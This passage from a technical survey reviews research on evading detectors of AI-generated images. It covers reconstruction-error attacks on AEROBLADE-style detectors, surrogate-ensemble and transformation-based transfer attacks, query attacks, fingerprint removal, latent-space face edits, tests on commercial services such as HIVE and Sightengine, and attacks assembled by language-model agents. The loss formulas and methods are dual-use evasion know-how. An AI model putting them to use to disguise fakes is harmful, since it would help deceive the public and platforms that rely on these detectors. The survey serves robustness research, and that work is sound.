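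*A Debiased Reconstruction-based Framework for Training-Free Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction in a detector called RDD, which also compares the image with a copy rotated by 90 degrees. Rotating a generated image makes it harder to reconstruct, but rotating a photograph makes little difference. RDD multiplies the resulting image score by the square of a latent score, which comes from the diffusion model rather than the autoencoder. Its average AUROC on GenImage was 0.981, against 0.932 for AEROBLADE.

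These figures depend heavily on the set-up, even with no attacker. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, rebuilt an AEROBLADE-style score with one autoencoder and ran it on 1,500 images from GenImage. Its AUROC was 0.740 or 0.825 depending only on which network computed the LPIPS distance. For images from one GAN, the AUROC was 0.91 after resizing and 0.53 at the original resolution. Fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were not the easiest to detect, although the theory suggests they should be, because its autoencoder belongs to the same family as the one in the test.

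### Raising the reconstruction error

An autoencoder is itself a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, use this to make fakes harder to reconstruct. Two of the three had also developed AEROBLADE. They run PGD with either of two losses, both of which the attack maximises over the change η:

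$$L_{\text{latent}} = \|E(x) - E(x+\eta)\|_2$$

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x+\eta,\; D(E(x+\eta))\big)$$

The latent-space attack moves the compressed image as far as it can from its starting point, because the decoder is expected to handle the unfamiliar result badly. The pixel-space attack directly increases the reconstruction error, which is almost exactly what AEROBLADE measures. Neither loss contains anything specific to HFI or RDD.

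Demchenko and colleagues tested the detectors on 300 generated images, from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 100 photographs. They altered only the fakes, with budgets from 1 to 10 gray levels and 20 steps per attack, and gave the same altered images to all three detectors. For RDD they used only the image score in these main tests. The AUROC of all three generally fell to 0.5 or less at 3 or 4 gray levels, where the reconstruction error no longer distinguishes fakes from photographs. The pixel-space attack was more effective than the latent-space attack, under which HFI's AUROC with the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder levelled off at about 0.4 as the budget increased.

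The sample is small, as the paper acknowledges. With 100 fakes from one generator and 100 photographs, chance alone can move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.08 in either direction. That is far too little to explain the collapse, but it makes finer comparisons uncertain, including whether a detector fails at 3 gray levels or 4, and whether RDD is slightly more robust than HFI, and HFI more robust than AEROBLADE.

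Demchenko and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but their measurements are mixed. At 3 gray levels, the structural similarity to the original was high, at about 0.96. The LPIPS distance was about 0.24 for the latent-space attack and 0.38 for the pixel-space attack. In *RAID*, the changes reached an average LPIPS of 0.24 only at 16 gray levels. LPIPS values from different set-ups are only roughly comparable, but the more effective attack probably degrades the image more visibly.

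Compression gives little protection. Saving the attacked images as JPEGs at quality 90 helped the detectors slightly because it disrupted the changes the attacker had calculated. Stronger compression cancelled this benefit because it also made the detectors less accurate.

### Why the attacker already has the model

The operator of a trained detector can at least keep its weights private. A reconstruction-based detector, however, works best with the autoencoder of the generator that made the fake, and an attacker who used an open generator already has that autoencoder. They can therefore mount what amounts to a white-box attack without stealing or imitating anything. They lack only the list of other autoencoders that the operator uses.

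Keeping a generator's autoencoder secret gives limited protection against this attack. Midjourney's users can't obtain its autoencoder, but most detector operators can't either, so they have to use a public one such as Stable Diffusion 2's. The attacker can compute the change on that one instead. Ricker and colleagues had suggested that companies publish the autoencoders of new generators so that others could detect the images, but publication would also help attackers.

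Adding more autoencoders may not protect the detector. The detector keeps the smallest error, and a single good reconstruction is enough to flag the image, so the attack has to raise the error for every autoencoder in the set. In the experiments by Demchenko and colleagues, it did so even when they computed the change on only one. They attribute this to the principle that the detectors share. The autoencoders also do the same job, so a change that takes an image outside the range of one seems likely to take it outside the range of the others. The effect was uneven, though, and detectors that used only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2 tended to keep the highest AUROC, whichever autoencoder the attack targeted.

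### RDD's latent score

The latent score, the part of RDD that the main tests left out, does offer some resistance. To compute it, RDD adds a little noise to the compressed image, or latent, and has the diffusion model predict that noise. The model was trained on real photographs, so it predicts the noise well for images that resemble them and less well for unfamiliar ones. RDD compares the prediction error with the error for a rotated copy of the latent, and treats a relatively large error as a sign that the image is fake.

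The attack therefore moves RDD's two scores in opposite directions. Pushing a fake out of the autoencoder's range raises its reconstruction error, which moves the image score towards "real", but it also makes the latent unfamiliar to the diffusion model, which moves the latent score towards "fake". Demchenko and colleagues tested this on 100 Midjourney images, using Stable Diffusion 2's models. Before the attack, the latent score's AUROC was close to 0.5 because the fakes were as familiar to the diffusion model as the photographs were. The AUROC rose as the attack got stronger, which improved the combined score.

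The benefit was significant against the latent-space attack, which moves the latent as far as possible and so causes the kind of change the latent score detects. It was considerably weaker against the pixel-space attack, which was already the more effective one. Neither attack was designed to evade the latent score. Stable Diffusion 2's diffusion model is as open as its autoencoder, so an attacker could add its prediction error to the loss and search for a change that evades both parts of RDD at once. Demchenko and colleagues did not test this attack, so their results do not show whether RDD would resist it.

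## Do attacks on image detectors work without access to the detector?

Attacks often work without access to the detector, though less reliably than when the attacker has its weights. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) sorts black-box attacks by whether the attacker uses the target's decisions, its scores, or other detectors that the attacker can run privately. The first two kinds take many queries to the target, and the third takes none.

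### How RAID combines seven detectors

Eddoubi and colleagues built *RAID* from 4,800 photographs from the web. They used the photographs' captions as prompts for four open generators, three versions of Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF, which produced 19,200 matching fakes. They then altered all 24,000 images with three attacks, each at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 gray levels, producing 216,000 adversarial images. The attacks were PGD, APGD and the Common Weakness Attack, which is designed for transfer.

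The surrogates were seven published detectors, all of which fail almost completely when an attacker has their weights. Some did badly on these images even without an attack. The ResNet-50 detector, for example, had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore retrained four of the seven on similar images, which raised the ResNet-50 detector's AUROC to 0.99.

The attack looks for one change that raises the average loss of all the surrogates:

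$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta_m)$$

Here *M* is the number of surrogates and θ<sub>m</sub> the weights of the *m*th one. If brightening a pixel fools one detector but increases the confidence of three others, the gradients partly cancel. The attack stops after ten steps because longer runs tend to overfit the surrogates and transfer less well.

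### Which detectors make good surrogates

To measure transfer, Eddoubi and colleagues computed image changes on one detector and tested them on the other six. They also attacked each detector using the other six together as surrogates. The table shows the AUROC when both fakes and photographs are altered, at a budget of 16 gray levels. A dash marks cases where a detector would be attacked with its own weights.

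| Target | No attack | Surrogate: CLIP with a simple classifier | Surrogate: modified ResNet-50 | Surrogates: the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.93 | – | 0.13 |
| ConvNeXt, trained with reconstructed images | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Classifier of 9-by-9-pixel patches | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| CLIP with a simple classifier | 0.95 | – | 0.82 | 0.12 |
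| CLIP, using its intermediate layers | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| CLIP, trained with reconstructed images | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

An attack computed on a single detector transfers mostly to detectors with the same type of network. Changes computed on the CLIP detector almost reversed the rankings of the two other CLIP-based detectors but barely affected the two ResNets, which are convolutional. Changes computed on the modified ResNet-50 defeated the other ResNet and the ConvNeXt, also convolutional, but did little to two of the three CLIP-based detectors. Whichever single detector the attacker used as a surrogate, at least one of the others lost at most 7.5% of its AUROC.

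Using all six surrogates together cut every target's AUROC by 54.7% to 97.6%. A single surrogate sometimes worked better. The modified ResNet-50 alone reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's AUROC to 0.01, while all six reduced it to 0.26. The combination helps an attacker who doesn't know what type of network the target uses. But 16 gray levels is a large budget, and the altered images had an average structural similarity of only 0.63 to the originals. At 8 gray levels, the combination cut AUROC by 48.3% to 93.6%.

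These attacks were also helped by surrogates similar to the target, since each ResNet was still a surrogate when the other was attacked. Mavali and colleagues attacked the modified ResNet-50 using two CLIP-based detectors and a ConvNeXt as surrogates, with changes limited to 8 gray levels. The detector's AUROC fell only from 0.854 to 0.503. In *RAID*, where the surrogates included the ordinary ResNet-50, it fell to 0.26 under the same limit.

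Transfer can also work in only one direction. Both groups tested the modified ResNet-50 against the same kind of ConvNeXt detector at 8 gray levels. Changes computed on the ResNet reduced the ConvNeXt's AUROC to 0.12 in one study and 0.007 in the other, while changes computed on the ConvNeXt left the ResNet's AUROC at 0.91 and 0.764. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between a CLIP-based detector, RINE, and an older convolutional one, GramNet. GramNet flagged only 6.2% of fakes after an attack prepared on RINE, but RINE still flagged 96.4% after an attack prepared on GramNet. The transfer from RINE to GramNet is also an exception to the rule that attacks transfer only within one type of network.

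Two detectors can share pretraining and training data as well as a type of network. To separate which of these might make attacks transfer, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces. They combined six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday objects or on face recognition) and five sets of fakes. They then used two attacks to compute evasions on every detector at 8 gray levels and tried them on the other 59, which gives 3,540 pairs per attack. Their attack success rate is the share of previously flagged fakes that the target misses after the attack.

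The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to that rate, comparing pairs of detectors that were otherwise alike. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, and the other applied small random transformations to the image while computing how to alter it.

| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
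| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same set of fakes in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad type (convolutional or transformer), different architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The effect of pretraining matters in practice because developers often build detectors on a few public foundation models, so an attacker may be able to guess which one a secret detector started from. The effect of training data suggests that *RAID* and the tests by Mavali and colleagues overstate how well attacks work without access to the detector, since several or all of the detectors in each study were trained on the same dataset.

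Attacks did poorly when the surrogate was chosen without any knowledge of the target. On average, AutoAttack succeeded on 7.2% of fakes and the other attack on 19.5%. The success rate rose to 64.5% when Mamede and colleagues counted a fake as hidden if a change made using any one of many surrogates fooled the target. They left out surrogates that had the target's architecture or had trained on all of the target's fakes.

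That figure is an upper bound. For a target trained on a single type of fake, these rules leave 30 surrogates, and with two attacks there are 60 versions of each image. Without feedback from the target, the attacker would have to guess which version works. The detectors were also fairly weak, with an average AUROC of 0.753 on a mixture of fakes, so some of the fakes may have been only just above the threshold before the attack. Still, the result shows that failed attacks from one surrogate are poor evidence that a detector is robust.

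### Tests on unrelated detectors

Eddoubi and colleagues also tested five recent detectors, trained by other groups, on the finished *RAID* images, which were computed using all seven surrogates. At 16 gray levels, the detectors lost between 20.0% and 81.1% of their AUROC.

| Detector | No attack | RAID images, 16 gray levels | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
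| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

Four more detectors, which Eddoubi and colleagues built on other pretrained networks, lost 12.6% to 27.7%. Some of these losses are close to the 9.8% to 15.9% that the original seven lost to random noise. The nine additional detectors had no noise control, so it is unclear how much of the smaller losses comes from the calculated pattern. Noise is unlikely to explain the results on DDA and OmniAID.

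The results on the five independent detectors are probably a better guide to how well an attack would work without access to the detector than the leave-one-out tests on the other seven. *RAID*'s simple averaging isn't the strongest way to combine surrogates. In the leave-one-out tests at 8 gray levels, the Common Weakness Attack cut the AUROC by 85.7% on average, compared with 70.6% for PGD. At 32 gray levels, the two were about equal.

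Attacks also transfer between reconstruction-based detectors with different training data and methods, as *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports.

### Why random resizing helps

Mavali and colleagues compared five black-box attacks on four detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4: the modified ResNet-50, the ConvNeXt and two based on CLIP. The test images, 750 real and 750 generated, came from three datasets. One contained fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, another fakes that people had mistaken for photographs, and the third images made by GPT-4o. Every attack had a budget of 8 gray levels.

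PGD on one surrogate detector reduced the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.488, and PGD on the three detectors other than the target reduced it to 0.140. The most effective attack, Diverse Input, reduced it to 0.020. It uses the same three surrogates but applies a random transformation, such as resizing, before computing each gradient.

Random resizing works because it discourages changes that depend on exact pixel positions. Suppose an attack brightens every second column of pixels by one gray level and darkens the columns in between. Halving the width of the image averages each bright column with a dark one, and the pattern disappears. Stripes sixteen pixels wide would mostly survive. If the image is a slightly different size at each step, fine patterns don't reliably raise the loss, and the attack moves towards patterns that work at many sizes. Detectors resize and crop their inputs in different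 ways, so these patterns are more likely to work on an unfamiliar detector.

The general form of this idea is expectation over transformation, the same averaging that lets attackers get past randomised defences. Instead of raising the loss on one version of the altered image, the attack raises the average over many:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[L\big(T(x+\delta),\, y,\, \theta\big)\right]$$

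Here *T* is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set 𝒯, such as small rotations or changes of scale. The exact average usually can't be computed, so the attack draws a few transformations at each step and averages their gradients. Mamede and colleagues drew ten per step, combining slight rotation, shifting, scaling and noise.

The evidence so far suggests that preparing an attack for transformations helps it transfer to unfamiliar detectors, although Eddoubi and colleagues expected the opposite. Adding random transformations improved the ensemble attack of Mavali and colleagues. In the experiments of Mamede and colleagues, the attack that used random transformations transferred more than twice as well as AutoAttack, but the two attacks also used different losses, so the transformations may not account for the whole difference.

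### What compression and resizing undo

Mavali and colleagues simulated two levels of the processing that social networks apply to uploaded images, because platforms' terms of service generally rule out live tests. Medium processing shrinks the image to 75% of its size and saves it as a JPEG at quality 50. High processing blurs it, halves its size, saves it at quality 20 and adds noise.

The averages in the paper don't all agree. For Diverse Input, the AUROC is 0.020 in the text but 0.000 in the main results table. The attack figures quoted here follow the text, which matches the paper's breakdown by dataset. The figures below for processed images are averages of that breakdown. The row without an attack comes from the main table because the breakdown doesn't include unattacked processed images.

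| Attack | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| PGD on one surrogate | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| PGD on three surrogates | 0.140 | 0.427 | 0.540 |
| Diverse Input | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.435 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.368 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Queries to the target | 0.649 | 0.645 | 0.571 |

Medium processing removed much of the effect of the ordinary ensemble attack but little of the effect of Diverse Input, which had taken resizing into account. After high processing, the detectors were poor even without an attack, with an AUROC of 0.666. All the attacks except Diverse Input lowered this only to between 0.54 and 0.57, so the processing caused most of the loss.

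The *RAID* images, which Eddoubi and colleagues did not design to survive processing, show a similar pattern. When they saved images attacked at 16 gray levels as JPEGs at quality 75, the relative drop in AUROC shrank from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2% on the three CLIP-based detectors. On the other four, it hardly changed, from 54.7–87.0% to 55.6–83.2%.

Mavali and colleagues' ensemble attack also lost more of its effect on CLIP-based detectors after the images were processed. Medium processing raised the AUROC of the two CLIP-based detectors from almost 0 to about 0.5, but that of the ConvNeXt only from 0.05 to 0.21. Compression therefore seems to protect CLIP-based detectors more, but only against image changes that were not designed to survive it. When the attack used Diverse Input, the AUROC of both CLIP-based detectors stayed at 0.07 or below after medium processing.

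*RAID*'s figures compare compressed, attacked images with originals that are neither attacked nor compressed, so they don't separate the effect of the attack from that of compression. Awad and colleagues measured the effect of compression alone on four detectors and found that JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the share of fakes flagged from 90.4% to 55.1%.

The Tricker attack adds almost nothing to the effect of JPEG compression. The paper that introduced Tricker reports that compression improves the attack's transfer, because the share of fakes flagged by unfamiliar detectors fell from 68.0% to 54.8%. But in the paper's own control, compression alone lowered the share to 55.1%. MIG, a stronger transfer attack, lowered it to 46.4% after compression.

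### One change for many images

The attacks on surrogates described so far start over for each image. A universal perturbation, such as Carlini and Farid's pasted patch of noise, is a single pattern that works on many images. The attacker computes it by raising the average loss over a collection of images.

In Mavali and colleagues' tests, a faint universal pattern computed on three surrogates reduced the average AUROC to 0.368. It was less effective than the ensemble attack on individual images, as one would expect, since the pattern can't adapt to each image's content. Medium processing also weakened it more than it weakened Diverse Input. If many people reuse the same pattern, a developer who obtains a copy can train a detector to recognise it.

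Tricker falls between the two approaches. It is a small neural network that disguises a fake by making changes specific to that image. Awad and colleagues train it against a surrogate detector, with a loss that rewards a "real" classification and penalises differences from the original image. Training took less than two and a half hours on average. After that, each image took about 13 milliseconds, compared with 0.37 to 15.8 seconds for MIG. Depending on the surrogate, Tricker's total time, including training, fell below MIG's after 608 to 7,956 images.

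Tricker is fast, but its attacks transfer less well to other detectors. The detector it had trained on flagged only 0.7% of its disguised fakes, which matches the best attacks on individual images. Detectors it had not trained on still flagged 68.0%, compared with 45.8% under MIG and 51.1% under a related attack, MuMoDIG. Tricker is therefore most useful to someone with thousands of images to disguise and a surrogate that resembles the target.

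### Learning from the target's answers

If the target returns a score, an attacker can estimate its gradient by adding a random pattern *u* to the image, subtracting the same pattern, and comparing the two scores. Repeating this with *n* patterns gives

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

where σ sets the strength of the patterns. Patterns that raise the score count positively and patterns that lower it count negatively, so the sum points roughly uphill. An image has so many pixel values that a few dozen patterns give only a crude estimate.

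Mavali and colleagues used an attack of this kind, and it was the weakest of their five, with an average AUROC of 0.649. They allowed at most 500 queries per image and used 50 for each estimate, which left about ten steps. They attribute the poor result to these limits, and results from attacks with higher limits support that explanation. In *TIGA*, Du, Bao and colleagues (2026) allowed 1,000 queries and changes of up to 16 gray levels against four detectors of generated faces. Square, the random search that changes one square of the image at a time, got 99.9% of the previously flagged fakes past the detectors, and SimBA, another query attack, got 70.9% past them.

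Success also depends on the target detector. In *Take Fake as Real*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2024) ran Square and SimBA against the detector FatFormer on images from three datasets. Square succeeded on 59% to 62% of the fakes and needed 178 to 340 queries on average, while SimBA succeeded on 16% to 23% and needed about 900 or more. Square's changes were also conspicuous. Du and colleagues describe coloured blotches on the faces, and Xie and colleagues measured a structural similarity to the originals of only about 0.5 to 0.6.

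Changes found by querying a detector tend to fool only that detector. Du and colleagues took images altered by the Square attack to fool one of their four detectors and tested them on a CLIP-based detector that wasn't used in the attack. That detector had passed 21% of the fakes as real before the attack but passed only 7% to 9% afterwards, so the attack made the fakes easier for it to catch. A platform could therefore benefit from running a second, unrelated detector, provided the attacker can't query that one too.

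Resizing is another obstacle. When Du and colleagues halved the size of the attacked images, the share of images from the Square attack that passed their ResNet-50 detector fell from 99% to 31%. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced Square's share only to 88%, but reduced SimBA's from 79% to 1%.

Operators can make query-based attacks harder by limiting the number of queries, watching for many near-identical images, or returning only a verdict. None of these measures stops an attack computed entirely on surrogate models.

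### Results on commercial detectors

Two groups have tested whether changes computed on public detectors also fool commercial ones. Both tests were small, and both relied on transfer alone.

Mavali and colleagues tested HIVE, a widely used commercial detector, on 200 images. Under attack, its average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766. They wanted to test more images, but the free web interface limited submissions. When the researchers disclosed the results, HIVE's team confirmed that they were valid.

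| Images | AUROC before attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from Synthbuster | 1.000 | 0.738 |
| 100 from Chameleon | 0.978 | 0.794 |
| Average | 0.989 | 0.766 |

HIVE was much more accurate than the academic detectors before the attack, and its performance fell far less under it. The share of fakes it flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate still dropped from 99% to 30%. This drop overstates how many fakes would escape in practice, because the attack also raised the scores of real photographs, and keeping false alarms at 5% therefore required a much higher threshold. At the threshold HIVE recommends, it still flagged 82% of the attacked Chameleon fakes but wrongly flagged about 31% of the attacked real photographs. For those images, AUROC fell more because real photographs were scored as fake than because fakes were scored as real.

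Eddoubi and colleagues tested HIVE and another service, Sightengine, on 50 fakes before and after the attack. Sightengine flagged 66% of the originals and none of the altered versions. HIVE flagged 60% of the originals and 44% of the altered versions, a difference of only eight images. Neither service flagged any of 50 unaltered photographs.

Another example is a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread online in 2023 and briefly affected the stock market. Sightengine rated the original image as fake with 70% confidence. After a change computed on a different detector was applied to the image, Sightengine rated it as real with 91% confidence.

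HIVE flagged nearly all of the unaltered fakes in one study and only 60% in the other. One possible reason is that the *RAID* images are small crops with compression typical of the web, which leaves less information for a detector to use. HIVE was vulnerable in both studies to changes computed on public detectors, but the results don't establish how often such an attack would succeed on a typical upload.

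Other tests of commercial services altered images in different ways. Xie and colleagues report evading a detector from Alibaba with a combination of blur, compression, noise and spots of light. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested two of Hive's detectors on images that commercial AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini had reworked. The detection rate of Hive's deepfake detector dropped to zero in many tests, and Gemini's versions also got past detectors of AI-generated images much more often. These images contained no noise calculated to fool a detector, so the results don't show whether Hive has become more robust to the attacks that Mavali and colleagues disclosed.

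## Can a fake image be disguised by changes other than faint noise?

Limiting changes to a few gray levels makes sense if an attacker has to keep a particular image intact. Someone who publishes a fake usually doesn't, because nobody else has seen the original, so any version that looks convincing and serves its purpose will do. Researchers began to exploit this freedom around 2019, at first mostly with faces generated by GANs.

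### Removing or planting fingerprints

The earliest of these attacks target the traces that a generator leaves. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, showed that each GAN leaves its own pattern in its images, as a camera's sensor does in photographs. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) reports that even a linear classifier can separate fakes from photographs by their frequency spectrum.

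Neves, Tolosana and colleagues (2019) removed fingerprints by passing fakes through an autoencoder. *Dodging DeepFake Detection via Implicit Spatial-Domain Notch Filtering* (2020) describes a similar attack, which adds noise to a fake and then reconstructs the image. The attack targeted a classifier that either names the GAN behind an image or labels the image real. Before the attack, the classifier labelled at most 0.11% of the fakes from each of four GANs as real. Afterwards, it labelled between 78.5% and 99.7% of them as real, depending on the GAN and type of noise.

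Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints*, removed the GAN's fingerprint from the frequency spectrum of the finished image. The attack does not optimise anything against a detector and, unlike some earlier attacks, does not require the attacker to interact with the detector or adjust the GAN.

An attacker can also plant a false camera fingerprint. In *SpoC Spoofing Camera Fingerprints* (2021), a network learns the traces of a real camera model and inserts them into generated images. These images fooled both software that identifies camera models and GAN detectors that were not used in training.

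Fingerprint removal probably works less well on newer detectors. Those built on foundation models rely mainly on low-to-middle frequencies, so removing a GAN's fine periodic pattern would leave many of their cues in place.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*, tried to make fakes resemble photographs as a group. GAN images often lack very bright and very dark areas and contain too much fine detail. The attack, StatAttack, therefore adjusts the brightness of local areas, blurs some parts more than others, and adds noise. It tunes all three together:

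$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_\theta(X_{\text{fake}}),\, X_{\text{real}}\big) + S(\theta)$$

Here *P*<sub>θ</sub> applies the three adjustments, and *S* keeps the brightness changes smooth. Only the noise has a limit on its size. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a surrogate detector extracts.

PGD alters a fake until the surrogate classifies it as real, but another detector may still classify it as fake. Every good detector has to accept real photographs, so a fake that resembles them should fool more detectors.

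Hou and colleagues tested this on four convolutional detectors and four sets of fake faces, using each detector in turn as the surrogate for the other three. Averaged over the 48 combinations, 61% of StatAttack's fakes passed as real, compared with 25% for PGD at 8 gray levels and 40% for VMI-FGSM, the most effective of the four standard attacks they ran.

This advantage did not come from visibly worse images, at least according to BRISQUE, which rates how natural an image looks without comparing it to an original. The average scores, where lower is better, were 29.1 for StatAttack, 28.8 for PGD and 28.3 for VMI-FGSM. With one surrogate, noise alone got 23% to 39% of the fakes past the other detectors and brightness changes alone got 27% to 37% past, but combining them raised this to 57% to 70%.

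The fakes transferred much less well to detectors that analyse the frequency spectrum. Between 11% and 26% of the fakes prepared on an ordinary ResNet passed those detectors, compared with at most 8.3% for the standard attacks.

Developers now test detectors against similar image changes. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition with 337 participants that tested detectors on images with an unknown mix of common and uncommon degradations. The best entries combined large foundation models trained on degraded images. Every detector was tested on the same images, so the competition did not measure resistance to degradations tuned against a particular detector, as StatAttack's are.

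### Changing the face

A generator makes each image from a latent code, a list of numbers that determines what the image shows. An attacker can search for a code whose image the detector classifies as real, as Carlini and Farid did with StyleGAN. But a small change to the code can turn a face into a different person's.

*AVA* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) restricted the search to attributes that people rarely notice or that don't affect identity.

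1. An encoder finds a latent code from which StyleGAN2 can redraw the fake. The attack then adjusts this code towards those that produce normal faces.
2. The attacker chooses from eleven attributes, such as skin tone, hairstyle, lipstick and how far the mouth is open. Each corresponds to a few of the 9,088 values that control StyleGAN2's output.
3. With the detector's weights, the attack follows the gradient of the detector's loss. It adds a penalty from a second network, which has learned which settings are natural.
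4. Without the weights, it generates many variants and discards those that look abnormal or that a face recognition model takes for someone else. It then recombines the variants with the lowest "fake" scores.

The choice of attribute made a large difference. Changing skin tone got 91% of fakes past one academic detector, while changing earrings got only 31% past it. When the attack could change more than six attributes, every detector in the white-box tests failed completely. The version of the attack that uses only the detector's scores succeeded more than 95% of the time against commercial detectors from Baidu and Tencent.

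In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024) started with StyleCLIP, which edits a face according to a text prompt, and retrained its generator to fool a surrogate detector built on a foundation model. The attacker then asks for an ordinary edit, such as lipstick, and gets a face that is already disguised. The attack requires no queries to the target detector. The retrained generator redraws the whole face, so the lipstick may not be what fools the detector.

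The attack significantly weakened all eight detectors that Abdullah and colleagues tested. Detectors that use frequency features were highly vulnerable, while those built on foundation models were more resistant, particularly if their foundation model was trained on more data than the attacker's.

Fake images from a customised generator may evade detection without any attack. Abdullah and colleagues counted more than 3,000 versions of Stable Diffusion that users had customised and shared online. They tested the detectors on images from 16 of these, and the true-positive rate of the worst-affected detector fell by an average of 54%.

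### The AADD-2025 challenge

Attacks through StyleGAN work mainly on faces, but diffusion models allow a similar search on almost any image. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that included both latent and pixel-level attacks. Thirteen teams altered fakes from GANs and diffusion models to make four detectors classify them as real.

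The teams had access to two of the detectors, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, both convolutional. The other two stayed hidden until the final evaluation. According to Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, these were a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and a DenseNet-121 that analyses frequencies. The score was

$$\sum_{f=1}^{4} \sum_{k=1}^{1403} \mathrm{SSIM}(x_k, x'_k) \cdot [\text{detector } f \text{ classifies } x'_k \text{ as real}]$$

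The bracket is 1 if the altered image *x*′<sub>k</sub> passes and 0 if it doesn't, so each success earned up to one point, depending on how closely the altered image resembled the original. The maximum score was 5,612.

| Place | Team | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MR-CAS | Search in a diffusion model's latent space | 2,740 |
| 2 | Safe AI | Combined gradients from several surrogates | 2,709 |
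| 3 | RoMa | Noise computed on four detectors | 2,679 |

Even the winning score was below the 2,806 points available for fooling only the two known detectors without noticeably altering the images. RoMa's images passed the known detectors about 98% of the time, but only 3.2% passed the hidden transformer and 3.9% the hidden frequency detector. The team had trained its own ViT-B/16 as a surrogate, but Göller and colleagues suspect it failed to help because the hidden detectors were trained on different photographs.

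*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes the same kind of latent-space entry as the one that won the competition. The method runs a diffusion model backwards to find the noisy latents from which the model would recreate the fake. It then adjusts the latent at one chosen step until the finished image fools the surrogate detectors, while a text description helps keep the content the same.

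Battiato and colleagues conclude that latent-space attacks outperform pixel-level ones. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because the winner was only 1.1% ahead of a team that combined gradients. The winning type of attack also uses classical techniques for improving transfer, such as random image transformations.

However, the scores may understate the difference in transfer. The top teams' average SSIM ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, and RoMa's was 0.93, so at least one of the other two seems to have changed its images much more. A team with an average SSIM of 0.74 would have needed roughly 3,700 successes to reach either of the top two scores, compared with RoMa's 2,857. Most of the additional successes would have had to be against the hidden detectors.

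### Attacks assembled by language models

Each of the attacks above follows a fixed recipe. Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, instead had AI agents adapt a combination of three attacks to each image. Its successor, which Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) present in *ARMOR++*, combines five:

- a faint change across the whole image;
- larger changes to a few influential pixels;
- a slight warping of the image, by up to two pixels;
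- a change computed while the image's frequencies vary at random;
- a change computed while blocks of the image are shuffled and rotated.

A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, marks regions of the image to focus on. A language model, Qwen3, chooses the initial settings and revises them after each of up to five rounds. Ordinary code then searches for the mixture that best fools three convolutional surrogates, so the language models control the settings more than the final mixture.

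The attack limits how much each pixel can change, including through warping. The limit is normally 8 gray levels but can rise to 16 if progress stalls, and SSIM must stay at or above 0.5. Korgialas and colleagues tested the attack on fakes from the AADD-2025 benchmark, but they used two transformers they had trained themselves as the detectors, so their results are not comparable with the competition's. The table gives the share of all fakes that passed as real.

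| Attack | ViT-B/16, low-quality images | Swin-B, low-quality images | ViT-B/16, high-quality images | Swin-B, high-quality images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR++ | 44.3% | 40.8% | 32.1% | 28.7% |
| ARMOR | 39.6% | 37.1% | 28.3% | 25.9% |
| AutoAttack's PGD | 19.6% | 18.3% | 14.9% | 13.1% |
| Diverse Input | 3.8% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

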